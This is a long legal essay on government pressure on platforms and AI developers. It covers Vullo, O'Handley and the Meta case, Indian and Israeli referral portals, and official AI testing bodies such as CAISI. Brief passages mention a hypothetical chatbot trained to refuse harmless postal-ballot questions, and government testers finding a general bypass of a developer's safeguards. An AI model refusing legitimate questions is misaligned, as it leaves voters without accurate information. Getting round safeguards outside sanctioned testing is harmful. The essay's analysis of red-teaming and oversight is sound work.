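Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. In 2018 she was already investigating insurance sold under the name of the National Rifle Association (NRA) because some of the policies broke state law. The NRA alleged that after a mass shooting at a Florida high school early that year, she set out to punish it for promoting guns.

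According to the complaint, she privately told one insurer that she would overlook unrelated technical infractions if it stopped providing NRA-branded policies. She also issued two public letters praising the "social backlash" against the NRA and encouraging the firms she regulated to review their ties with it. The insurer allegedly told the NRA that it had to end their relationship because it feared losing its licence, and several banks withdrew bids for the NRA's business.

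The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* recounts that a trial judge thought companies could hear a "veiled threat" in this. The Second Circuit disagreed and dismissed the claim. It found the letters even-handed in tone and thought it natural for a regulator to pursue companies that had broken the law.

In May 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official may not do indirectly what the Constitution bars her from doing directly. Under the Court's standard, a plaintiff must plausibly allege that the official acted to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech, and that someone could reasonably take the official's conduct, in context, as a threat.

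The Court treated Vullo's alleged offer of leniency as equivalent to a threat. Some of the insurers really had broken the law, but Vullo still could not enforce insurance law to punish the NRA's views. Her power over the companies made them less likely to feel free to refuse, though power alone does not decide a case. The recipient's reaction is likewise only a guide to whether the official was persuading or coercing. Justice Neil Gorsuch also criticized the Second Circuit for judging each allegation in isolation.

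The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) notes that the Court assumed the NRA's allegations were true because the case came up on a motion to dismiss. The Court therefore did not find that Vullo had coerced anyone. It also did not settle whether a threat of bad publicity is coercive by itself, when an individual legislator can coerce, or whether officials may pressure a company into carrying speech rather than removing it. The Fifth Circuit had held that officials can violate the First Amendment through "significant encouragement", without any threat, but the Supreme Court did not take up that idea and focused on coercion.

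### Lakier's categorical rule

Lakier reads *Vullo* as forbidding every intentional attempt to use informal power to escape the limits on formal power. The size of the threat or promise does not matter, and neither does the legal status of the speech. The official breaks the rule even if the company holds out. (Speakers who sue face a separate hurdle. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, the Court required them to trace a particular loss to the pressure.)

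She defends so strict a rule partly because informal pressure is hard to see. Officials don't have to publish their phone calls the way legislatures have to publish laws, so judges would rarely have the evidence to measure the force of a threat. She also points out that public anger and official pressure often arrive together. If a plaintiff had to prove that the official caused the removal, officials could escape responsibility by arguing that the company was responding to its customers. Companies may encourage this confusion. In a 1976 case about FCC pressure to restrict sex and violence on early evening television, network executives testified that the decision was theirs alone. The judge rejected that testimony after reading what the FCC's chairman had written at the time.

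The rule would reach well beyond regulators like Vullo. Lakier thinks a legislator could violate it by threatening a hearing or funding cut that they could plausibly deliver. She would also extend it to threats of publicity. In her view, an official may hold a press conference denouncing a company but may not offer to cancel it if the company complies. Dart's phone calls would then have been unlawful even without the hint about money laundering, on which the Seventh Circuit relied.

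Lakier's reading has good support in *Vullo* itself. The pressure was gentler than in *Bantam Books*, and the Second Circuit had dismissed the case partly for that reason. But the justices presented their decision as an application of settled law and did not expressly disavow the lower courts' stricter rulings. Derek Bambauer, another scholar of jawboning, thought the Court had decided the case on procedural grounds without supplying the framework that commentators wanted. Lakier accepts that lower courts may confine *Vullo* to its facts. "Intentional evasion" is also a looser phrase than the Court's standard, which requires a bad purpose and a message that someone could reasonably understand as a threat. An official who privately hopes to silence a critic but conveys no threat or promise has not coerced anyone on either reading.

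Later rulings have not settled the disagreement. The Second Circuit dismissed the NRA's suit again in 2025, before any trial, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. Three law firms, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey, won rulings that year against President Trump's executive orders targeting them. Lakier counts these as successful claims of coercion, though the government appealed. They were easier cases than a politely worded flag would be, because the president had issued formal orders against named firms.

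Other disputes are closer to the 1971 episode. The news-rating company NewsGuard sued the Federal Trade Commission in February 2026, after the agency approved a merger between two advertising firms on condition that the merged company not subscribe to ratings like NewsGuard's. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened stations with fines or the loss of their licences if they kept airing Jimmy Kimmel's talk show after his remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. ABC suspended the show but brought it back the following week. Companies in ABC's position seldom sue, since the regulator can hurt them in many other ways. The plaintiffs in *Backpage* and *Vullo* were the speakers who were harmed, not the card companies and insurers that officials had approached.

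### The case for letting officials speak

A broad rule could also discourage officials from saying useful things. Daphne Keller, writing for the Knight Institute before *Vullo*, argued that officials should be able to yell at platforms. Voters elect officials to pursue stated goals, and platforms need to know when an official is angry or wants to change the law. A court that shielded companies from such messages would exclude those companies from the discussion.

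Several courts have agreed. In 1983 the Second Circuit ruled for a New York City welfare official who had urged department stores not to stock a board game that mocked people on public assistance. The official had no enforcement power over the stores, and Volokh wonders whether the case would have looked different if the request had come from the sheriff.

A harder case arose after a federal commission on pornography wrote to 7-Eleven and other retailers in 1986. The commission told them that a witness had accused them of distributing pornography, and invited them to respond before it named distributors in its report. Many stopped selling *Playboy* and *Penthouse*. Some also temporarily withdrew *Cosmopolitan* and *American Photographer*, according to the magazines that sued. The appeals court in Washington found no threat, and held that officials must be free to criticise publications they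 cannot regulate. Lakier disagrees. She thinks the letter's only purpose was to use the fear of bad publicity, and notes that the commission never had to defend its reliance on one witness.

Volokh, one of the NRA's lawyers in *Vullo*, gives examples that are easier to defend. A security official might warn a newspaper that a story would endanger intelligence sources. Another official might send editors evidence that an opinion piece is wrong and ask them not to run it, and they might be grateful. A correction about ballot envelopes is much like the second request.

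Volokh also suggests borrowing an approach from labour law to keep such requests lawful. When American courts judge what an employer tells workers about unions, they consider that workers depend on the employer and so are quick to pick up hints. If courts did the same for companies and their regulators, officials could still make requests but would have to take more care to show that they would not retaliate against a company that refused.

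Lakier accepts most of this. She thinks President Biden could lawfully accuse social media companies of "killing people" with medical misinformation, as long as he attached no threat. She also thinks warnings from election officials benefit companies. She disagrees with Keller mainly about publicity. Keller would have courts examine hidden messages more closely than public ones, because critics can expose a public bluff and employees can resist it more easily. This is a sensible guide, but publicity cannot excuse a threat. The Supreme Court counted Vullo's letters against her even though they were public.

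Some arguments would restrict officials more than *Vullo* does. If the police ask someone to search a roommate's papers, courts may treat the search as the state's even without a threat. Volokh asks whether a request to remove speech should be treated the same way, and leaves the question open. Ashutosh Bhagwat, a law professor, objects that under the Fifth Circuit's version of this idea, the FBI would violate the First Amendment by telling a platform that an account was a front for the Islamic State and persuading it to close the account. Lakier agrees that such a rule would make too much ordinary government speech unlawful.

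### Three versions of the envelope message

In the first version, which is the original example, an office with no power over the developer sends it a factual correction. Judges applying either of the older tests would probably find no coercion, and Keller and Lakier would both allow the message. Only a theory that covers requests without threats, such as significant encouragement, would put its constitutionality in doubt.

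Now suppose state law lets the same office fine companies that publish false information about voting, and the office sends the same message without mentioning fines. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach to the FBI, the office's authority might be enough to make the message coercive. Judges who require force would look for a threat and find none. Under *Vullo*, which falls between these positions, a court would consider the office's power together with any deadline, any follow-up calls, and whether the office had fined companies that ignored earlier messages.

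Lakier advises officials in this position to explain their legal reasoning and the limits of their authority. The office could state that its message is not an enforcement notice and that it will not penalise the developer for disagreeing. To rely on its power to fine, it needs a valid law. Brennan allowed officials to help companies comply with valid laws, but the office could not use the prospect of a fine to make the developer remove answers that the law does not cover.

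In the third version, the state's chief election officer tells reporters that AI companies that mislead voters will "regret doing business here", and a week later the office sends the same polite message. After *Vullo*, a court should read the two together, and the polite wording would offer little protection. For Lakier, the office would have unconstitutionally coerced the developer if the developer could reasonably conclude that it would be penalized for refusing, even if the office could not easily impose a penalty. Judges following *Maxwell* would ask what the officer could actually do to the company. Keller would give some weight to the officer having spoken in public, and more if the remark called for new legislation. She also distinguishes threats connected with the request from unrelated ones, such as a threat of a tax investigation, but does not say how much the difference should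 count.

Even in the third version, the office's purpose could be a problem for the plaintiff. The falsity of the original answer might not excuse a threat, since neither *Bantam Books* nor *Vullo* depended on whether the targeted speech had constitutional protection. But the office wanted a correct answer about envelopes, and the voter is complaining about collateral refusals that the office never sought. In *Bantam Books*, by contrast, Brennan described the loss of sales as the "obviously intended result" of the commission's work. A court could more easily infer that the office's staff had wanted the refusals if they noticed that the chatbot no longer discussed postal ballots and thanked the developer, as the commissioners used to thank Silverstein for his cooperation.

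## When a developer or a reporter counts as the government

Even if a court finds that the election office never threatened anybody, the voter's lawyers could argue that the office and the developer worked together so closely that the retraining was the government's own act. The First Amendment would then limit what the developer did. American courts accept such arguments only in exceptional cases, and they have several tests for identifying those cases.

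### Four routes to state action

In *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co.* (1982), an oil supplier claimed that the operator of a Virginia truck stop owed it money. State law let a creditor freeze a debtor's property before trial, and the supplier did so with the help of a court clerk and a sheriff. The Supreme Court treated the supplier as a state actor. It set two requirements. The harm must come from a right that the state created or a rule that the state imposed, and it must be fair to describe the private party as a state actor.

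The supplier met the requirement of fairness through joint action, which is cooperation between officials and a private party so close that the law attributes the private party's conduct to the state. Another route comes from *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), which makes the state responsible for a private decision if the state used "coercive power" or gave "significant encouragement", to the point where the law must treat the choice as the state's own. The plaintiffs were nursing home residents with publicly funded care who objected when the homes decided to move them to a lower level of care. They lost because the homes and their doctors had relied on medical judgment, and the state's approval of such decisions was not enough.

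Under the public function test from *Halleck*, a private party can also count as the government if it performs a traditional and exclusive function of government. Running an election is such a function, but explaining how to vote almost certainly isn't, because newspapers, parties and civic groups have always done it too. A developer therefore wouldn't become a state actor under this test just because its chatbot answers questions about postal ballots.

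The federal rules in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) required railroads to test workers for drugs after some accidents, and allowed them to test in other cases where a supervisor had reasonable grounds for suspicion. The Supreme Court held that even the optional tests counted as government searches, rejecting the government's argument that they were private. The rules overrode state laws and union agreements that would have prevented the tests, gave the government a right to some of the results, and took workers who refused a test off their jobs. Officials had also made plain their "strong preference for testing." The Court still upheld the testing as reasonable, so a finding of state action does not mean that the state broke the law.

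### Why Twitter remained a private company

O'Handley's case against Twitter failed the first *Lugar* requirement. The Ninth Circuit held in *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023) that Twitter's right to restrict his tweet came from the user agreement he had accepted, and that Twitter was enforcing its own Civic Integrity Policy, which covered unverified claims of election rigging. O'Handley compared the California statute that created the election unit to the Virginia procedure in *Lugar*, but the California statute gave Twitter no power like the one Virginia gave the oil supplier over the debtor's property, or any other power.

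Earlier decisions had been inconsistent about whether a plaintiff must meet both requirements, so the judges also considered whether Twitter was a state actor. To assess whether the state had pressured Twitter, they compared the flag with a 1987 case in which a deputy county attorney threatened to prosecute a telephone company unless it dropped another firm's dial-a-message service. The election unit had made "a request with no strings attached", without threatening Twitter or offering it anything.

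O'Handley also alleged joint action, which a plaintiff can show by proving a conspiracy or that officials were deeply involved in the private party's decisions. A conspiracy requires a shared aim of violating constitutional rights, and the judges thought he had shown at most a shared aim of dealing with election misinformation quickly. The court had previously found deep involvement where Las Vegas police trained casino guards and authorised them to issue citations with legal force, and where private medical staff, working in premises leased from a state psychiatric hospital, confined a man after his arrest and a prosecutor was heavily involved in the decision.

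Twitter's dealings with California looked more like those between Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) and a government drug task force. The power company ran an undercover investigation with the task force and then barred a worker from its plant. The task force shared information but took no part in barring him. California's officials likewise sent reports, and Twitter's employees read the posts and decided what to do. The judges wrote that Twitter "never took its hands off the wheel". They also saw nothing wrong with Twitter giving official reports priority, since it could do the same for a civil society group it trusted.

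Under the opinion, a threat of prosecution might have been enough for O'Handley to show state action, and so might a reward so large that Twitter had no real choice. He could also have alleged that officials took part in the decision to suspend him or helped to write the Civic Integrity Policy, but he alleged neither. More flags would probably not have helped, because the judges said that repeated use of the portal did not change the analysis, though they noted that he had alleged only one message about himself. In a footnote, they accepted that a company otherwise deeply intertwined with the government could still be liable even if it made a particular decision independently.

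This reasoning is weakest where it relies on the company's own rules. In her post for the Knight Institute, Keller finds it strange to call platforms' rules voluntary when years of official pressure have often shaped them. Her example is lawful posts related to terrorism, which platforms removed more and more widely in the 2010s under pressure from leaders such as Theresa May. A developer's model policy could raise the same doubt. A rule against misleading election information is broad enough to cover almost any correction an election office might request, so the developer could nearly always say it had applied its own rule.

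### What the parties must have agreed to do

Children's Health Defense, a group founded by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. that campaigns against what it sees as the dangers of vaccines, had much more evidence of contact with officials. From 2019 Meta labelled the group's Facebook posts, disabled its donation button and made its posts harder to find. In 2021 Meta gave selected staff at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) access to a portal for reporting posts. These staff could choose a reason from a menu that included "Vaccine Discouragement" and list up to 20 links in one report.

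The group still lost, with the judges split two to one on the constitutional claim against Meta. In the Ninth Circuit's *Children's Health Defense v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the majority held that joint action requires an agreement on a specific act. The CDC had said it was working with social media companies to "contain" misinformation, but containing it could mean removing posts, making them less prominent or answering them with other information. The portal did not show an agreement either, for the reason given in O'Handley's case. The majority wrote that Meta "does not become an agent of the government" by deciding that the CDC is sometimes right.

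The group also argued that Meta had borrowed its standard from the government, because Mark Zuckerberg had said the company deferred to the CDC for authoritative information. The argument relied on the first of two appeals by the worker barred from PG&E's plant. He had alleged that nuclear regulators pressed PG&E to adopt a policy excluding anyone who used or sold drugs, and the court let his case proceed because such a policy would have dictated the decision to exclude him. He lost his second appeal because he could prove only that PG&E knew regulators were worried about drugs and that it wanted to score "Brownie points" with them. The majority thought Meta's position was similar, and that "misinformation" was too vague to dictate Meta's decisions.

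The court also treated failure to meet *Lugar*'s first requirement as enough to defeat a claim, relying on a 2024 Supreme Court case, whereas the *O'Handley* judges had been unsure. It doubted, without deciding, whether a plaintiff should sue a company that officials had coerced, since the company would itself be a victim.

Judge Daniel Collins, relying on *Skinner*, dissented on the claim for an injunction against Meta. Section 230 of the Communications Act gives platforms broad immunity for hosting other people's posts and for removing them, and Collins argued that no platform of Facebook's size could exist without that immunity. He therefore saw Meta's control over users' speech as a power the government had conferred, like the railroads' power to test their workers. Like the workers, the users had no say, and officials had made clear what they wanted. White House staff had complained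 privately that Meta was not stopping twelve named critics of vaccines, including Kennedy. Meta reported back on its action against the critics, adjusted its policies in discussion with officials, and built the portal.

The majority reasoned that the immunity does not favor removal, because it protects a platform whether it removes a post or leaves it up. Much of the disagreement was also about evidence. The most revealing emails came to light only after the district court had dismissed the case. Collins would have let the group add them to its complaint, partly because outsiders have difficulty uncovering private dealings between officials and companies. The majority refused to rely on the emails and thought they would not help the group, since they showed that Meta and the government regularly disagreed.

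Collins's argument would be harder to make against the developer in the postal-ballot example. Section 230 shields a service from liability for information that someone else provides. A chatbot composes its own answers, so the immunity may not cover them. If it doesn't, the government would not have given the developer a comparable power. The developer would also be silencing its own product rather than millions of users. But his point about officials helping to adjust a company's policy does not depend on Section 230, and it fits a model policy well. Even Collins thought the case would have been much harder if Meta had only listened to officials' complaints.

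Other plaintiffs have done no better in the Ninth Circuit. In April 2024 the court applied the O'Handley ruling to reject a similar claim against Twitter and Facebook by a user named Hart (Ninth Circuit, 2024). That August it refused to order YouTube to restore videos of Kennedy's that the company had removed during his presidential campaign (Calvert, 2024, *The Supreme Court's Recent Rulings Buttress Platforms' Wins*). In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined, without giving a reason, to hear Children's Health Defense's appeal (Sherman, 2025, *Supreme Court denies review of case by group founded by RFK Jr*), which does not mean it endorsed the lower court's ruling.

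Ten weeks after *Vullo*, the Ninth Circuit again asked in the Meta case whether pressure would "overwhelm" a company, a standard that Lakier thinks *Vullo* rejected. The two positions may be compatible, because Lakier is concerned with when an official breaks the law, while the Ninth Circuit was deciding when a company's choice counts as the state's. A judge could hold that an official made an unlawful threat and that the company's response was still its own choice.

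### When the reporter is the government

The voter might also sue whoever sent the flag. If the sender was a private hotline rather than an election office, a court would first have to decide whether it counted as the government. In the leading case on such bodies, AOL's filter stopped an email from Walter Ackerman because one of its four attached images matched the digital fingerprint of an image that AOL staff had judged to be child abuse material. AOL reported the email, as federal law requires, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private corporation. An analyst there opened the email and viewed all four images without a warrant, and NCMEC alerted the police.

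Ackerman argued that this was a government search. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit agreed that NCMEC counted as the government. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote in the court's opinion that a body's status depends on what it does, not on how its founders organised it. The Supreme Court had already held that Amtrak, the passenger rail corporation, was part of the government, and Gorsuch found it hard to see why a body with special law enforcement powers should be treated differently.

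The table compares the features the court relied on with those of a hypothetical hotline. The hotline is a private charity that a state has designated to collect complaints about chatbots' answers on voting and pass them to developers.

| NCMEC in 2016 | Private voting hotline |
|---|---|
| Had law enforcement duties and powers that no other private body had | None |
| Internet companies had to report child abuse images to it or face penalties | Developers would owe it no reports |
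| Its confirmation of a report obliged the company to preserve evidence | Its messages would have no legal effect |
| Could lawfully receive and view images that would be a crime for others to possess | No need, since anyone may read a wrong answer about envelopes |
| A statute required it to perform more than a dozen functions | Possible, if the state set its duties in detail |
| Received up to 75 percent of its budget from the federal government | Possible |
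| Almost a quarter of its board represented government or law enforcement | Possible |
| Several law enforcement agencies had staff in its building | Unlikely |

The hotline could share NCMEC's funding, board and statutory duties, but it would lack the legal powers that Gorsuch relied on to distinguish NCMEC from ordinary grant recipients and licence holders. The hotline would therefore probably not be a governmental entity.

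A private party that is not itself a government entity might still be the government's agent. The Tenth Circuit held in the alternative that NCMEC was one, under a test that considers whether the government knew of and accepted the conduct and whether the private party meant to help law enforcement. Congress did not require NCMEC to open Ackerman's email, but it had paid for such work and permitted it. NCMEC's own motives did not prevent it from being an agent, because agents commonly serve themselves as well as their principals. The court contrasted NCMEC with bounty hunters who had searched a house to earn a reward. Oklahoma's regulation of the bail bond business was not enough to make those bounty hunters its agents.

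On that reasoning, a hotline that a state created, funded and told to monitor chatbots could well be the state's agent when it sends a flag. But the test was designed for searches, and a court might not apply it to speech. Being a state agent would also matter less for the hotline than it did for NCMEC, because the Constitution generally forbids the government to open private email without a warrant but does not forbid it to tell a company that an answer is wrong. A hotline acting for the state could do whatever the election office could do, including send any number of polite flags.

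Whether the hotline counts as the government would matter if it did something the state is forbidden to do. If it warned a developer that it would report a refusal to the attorney general, a court could treat the warning as official coercion. If it flagged only answers that favoured one party, it could face an equal protection claim. O'Handley brought such a claim against California and lost because he did not identify any other conservatives the election unit had targeted or any liberals it had spared.

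In Ackerman's second appeal, the Tenth Circuit (2020) restated that NCMEC was a government actor but allowed prosecutors to use the evidence under an exception for investigators who act in good faith.

### Official referrals in Israel and India

Courts outside the United States have decided cases about similar reporting channels on different grounds. In *Adalah*, an Israeli government unit asked platforms to apply their own terms of service, much as California's officials did with Twitter. The challengers argued that the unit had mislabelled lawful Palestinian dissent. Israel's Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 2021. According to Keller, the challengers had not shown that the platforms acted against their will, or even that they removed any lawful posts.

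Unlike the Israeli users, O'Handley knew which tweet the officials had flagged and had a copy of the message. Keller thinks that telling affected users about the unit's role would have solved much of the problem. She also thinks the unit almost certainly described lawful speech as illegal, and that small platforms would struggle to notice this because they may have nobody who reads the language of a post.

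India's Sahyog portal has much more legal force. Government agencies use it to send notices requiring platforms to remove unlawful material. X challenged the portal in the Karnataka High Court, but Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected the challenge on 24 September 2025, calling the portal "an instrument of public good". India already had a formal procedure for blocking content, in section 69A of its Information Technology Act. The portal instead relies on section 79, which protects platforms from liability for their users' posts unless they ignore an official notice. As The Quint (2026) explains, the judge treated one clause of section 79 as a blocking power in its own right. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal* criticises the judgment at length.

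On that reading, a Sahyog notice is closer to an order than a flag. Business Standard (2025) reported X's public complaint that officers could demand removal without a judge or a hearing for the speaker, and that a platform that refused risked criminal liability. Under the American tests, a court would have little difficulty treating a removal compelled by such a notice as the government's action, because the rule comes from the state and the company is not free to refuse.

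The compliance rates are nevertheless similar. X told the court that it had received 29,118 government removal requests in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641 of them, or 91 percent, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of 'Sahyog' portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. X cited this rate to show that it did not defy Indian law. California's election unit reported a 98 percent rate for its voluntary requests.

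Justice Nagaprasanna also held that X, as an American company without a registered office in India, could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls the reasoning weak, partly because the constitutional guarantee of equality does cover foreign companies. An American chatbot developer resisting an Indian notice would presumably face the same obstacle, so its users might have to bring the case, and they may not know that there is one to bring. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) reports that officials are making platforms take down posts by journalists, activists and political parties with little transparency or legal recourse.

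X appealed, and in March 2026 the Karnataka High Court asked the government to respond. The appeal has since stalled. By August the Supreme Court of India had halted four cases about the portal in the Karnataka and Bombay High Courts at the request of the central government, which wants the Supreme Court to decide them itself (Hindustan Times, *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal*, 2026; Bar & Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). X also asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction that it join the portal (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026). Twitter, by contrast, had built its own portal and chosen which officials to admit.

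### From a shared inbox to automatic retraining

Suppose the American election office and the developer at first share only an inbox. The office reports wrong answers there, and the developer's staff decide what to do about them. O'Handley's case involved this arrangement, and under the Ninth Circuit's rulings the developer remains a private actor even if it reads the office's messages first and usually agrees with them.

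After a few months the two sides agree on categories, such as wrong deadlines and wrong rules about envelopes. Meta's portal also had categories, but they were much vaguer, such as "misinformation", and Meta had not promised to treat the posts in any particular way. If the developer also promised that the model would decline any question in a category, the two sides would have agreed on a specific act, which the plaintiffs in the Meta case could not show. A promise to correct errors would be less of a risk, because a court would probably conclude that both sides wanted accurate answers.

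Suppose next that officials help to draft the model policy. O'Handley failed to allege this fact, and it helped persuade Collins. Joint drafting alone probably would not be decisive, since a company may consult officials, accept their wording because it is better, and keep the final say. Much would depend on the drafts. If the developer proposed answering questions about postal ballots with links to official websites, but the office insisted that the model say nothing and the developer complied, the voter could argue that the office wrote the rule that caused the harm. That would do much to satisfy *Lugar*'s first requirement.

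The digital rights group EFF has proposed a stricter standard for suing a platform. The government must have replaced the company's editorial policy with its own, the company must have willingly let the government apply that policy to the speech in question, and the speaker must have no remedy against the government. Joint drafting might meet the first condition, but it would not show that the developer had let the government apply the policy.

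Finally, suppose the developer connects the inbox to its training system, so that every flag from the office produces new training examples and nobody at the company reviews them. The office's judgment would then take effect directly. AOL's filter also worked without a person checking each email, and the *Ackerman* judges still treated AOL as a private party, but that filter matched images that AOL's own employees had judged. The *O'Handley* judges relied on the fact that Twitter's employees decided "in every case", which the developer's employees would not be doing. The developer could truthfully reply that it chose to build the system and can switch it off, but the voter would still have a strong argument for joint action because the company let officials change the model's training without review.

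Automatic retraining could also make the office liable. The court rejected O'Handley's free speech claim against California because Twitter had decided for itself how to respond to the state's request. If every message from the office changes the model, the office is doing more than making requests, so the voter could sue it for suppressing answers without having to prove a threat. If that claim succeeded, the developer would not be liable under EFF's standard, because the voter would have a remedy against the government.

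The voter's complaint about collateral refusals would still be difficult to sustain at each of these stages, because under *Blum* the state must be responsible for the specific conduct the plaintiff challenges. If the developer trained the model with refusals because they were easier to write than corrections, that choice looks like the developer's own, even in the automatic system. The voter's case would be much stronger if the agreement called for refusals, or if the office kept sending flags even though it could see that each one made the model refuse more questions.

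## Official testers and hotlines that report on AI models

Some official bodies already work more closely with AI developers than the election office in the example does. They test models, often before public release, and report problems to the developer. Most of their reports are about cyberattacks, weapons or images of child abuse, and these reports raise far fewer free speech problems than a report about politics would.

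### The American and British institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It gets access to models through agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. According to the official release, reprinted as OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the two older agreements now reflect directions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the president's AI Action Plan. Lutnick has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, so it is a designated reporter.

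CAISI may test a model before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure capabilities that the model's refusals would otherwise hide. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

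The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the technology ministry, has no statutory power over developers, and depends on the access they grant. Its testers look at risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that escape human control.

The best evidence of what developers changed is their own accounts. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The British institute had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote in the same month that government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, which led it to redesign them instead of patching a single gap. The companies chose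 which findings to disclose, so these accounts can't show how often they declined to act, or which harmless requests their models began to refuse afterwards.

The testers cooperate more closely with the company than California's election unit did with Twitter, because they work on the company's defences with its help. A plaintiff might argue that this amounts to joint action, but would also have to show a loss of protected expression, and closing a security hole in an agent takes nothing away from an ordinary user.

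### Voluntary testing in the United States

By autumn 2026, the US federal government had several arrangements for checking advanced AI models, but the only one that would bind developers was a bill whose text had not been published.

| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No | The developer decides |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | No | The order sets no penalty |
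| September accord | Only "morally", in President Trump's phrase | Auditors report to a committee of the company's board |
| Senate draft | Yes, if it became law | The government could block a release, and the company could go to court |

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, tells officials to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. Developers of those models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

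The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's decision could not sue under the order itself. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House wrote on social media that it was not overseeing AI models because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

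Officials completed the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on it, reports that it covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, with restricted access to the models and detailed logs of who uses them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still secret on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined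 to produce the key ones.

The secrecy matters for free speech as well as for security. The order limits the benchmark to cyber capabilities, but outsiders can't check whether officials have kept to that limit when talking to developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's double role because nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres with no funding from developers should assess the standards. That would take more time, but many of these centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

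A company can decline to take part without breaking any rule, though it may not feel free to do so. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" and describes the classified benchmarks and review window that the government is building around it. The officials in charge are from the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, all of which can affect a large technology company in other ways. Under *Vullo*, that power alone would not make the arrangement coercive.

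On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord leaves open whether these steps will become law. It makes the auditor answer to the company, so an auditor's complaint about a model would not be official unless the government started choosing the auditors or telling them what to look for.

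The Senate draft would go much further. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it considers unsafe, but they had not agreed how far that power would extend. No text was public in mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

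A decision to block a model would be an order that a judge could review, which is more protection than Silverstein had when the Rhode Island commission sent him its lists. But the power to block would also change how developers read the government's flags. A developer that received a friendly suggestion from CAISI a week before a launch would know that the same government could stop the launch. The draft concerns catastrophic risks, so officials could not lawfully use it against a chatbot's politics, but a company with a release date to meet might follow the suggestion rather than risk a delay.

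### Testing models for child abuse images in Britain

To test whether an image model will produce child abuse material, a researcher has to prompt it to do so. If it does, the researcher may have committed a crime, because British law forbids making such images, including realistic computer-generated ones. The UK government said in a policy paper that, as a result, developers cannot identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked.

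Much of what is known about these images comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that receives reports of child abuse material, assesses it and works to get it taken down. Its analysts handle illegal images under an understanding between the police and prosecutors. In November 2025 the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* cited IWF figures showing that reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025. The percentage increase given in the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) implies that it found 13 in 2024. The IWF also found a webpage linking to models that offenders had adapted to produce the likenesses of 128 named victims.

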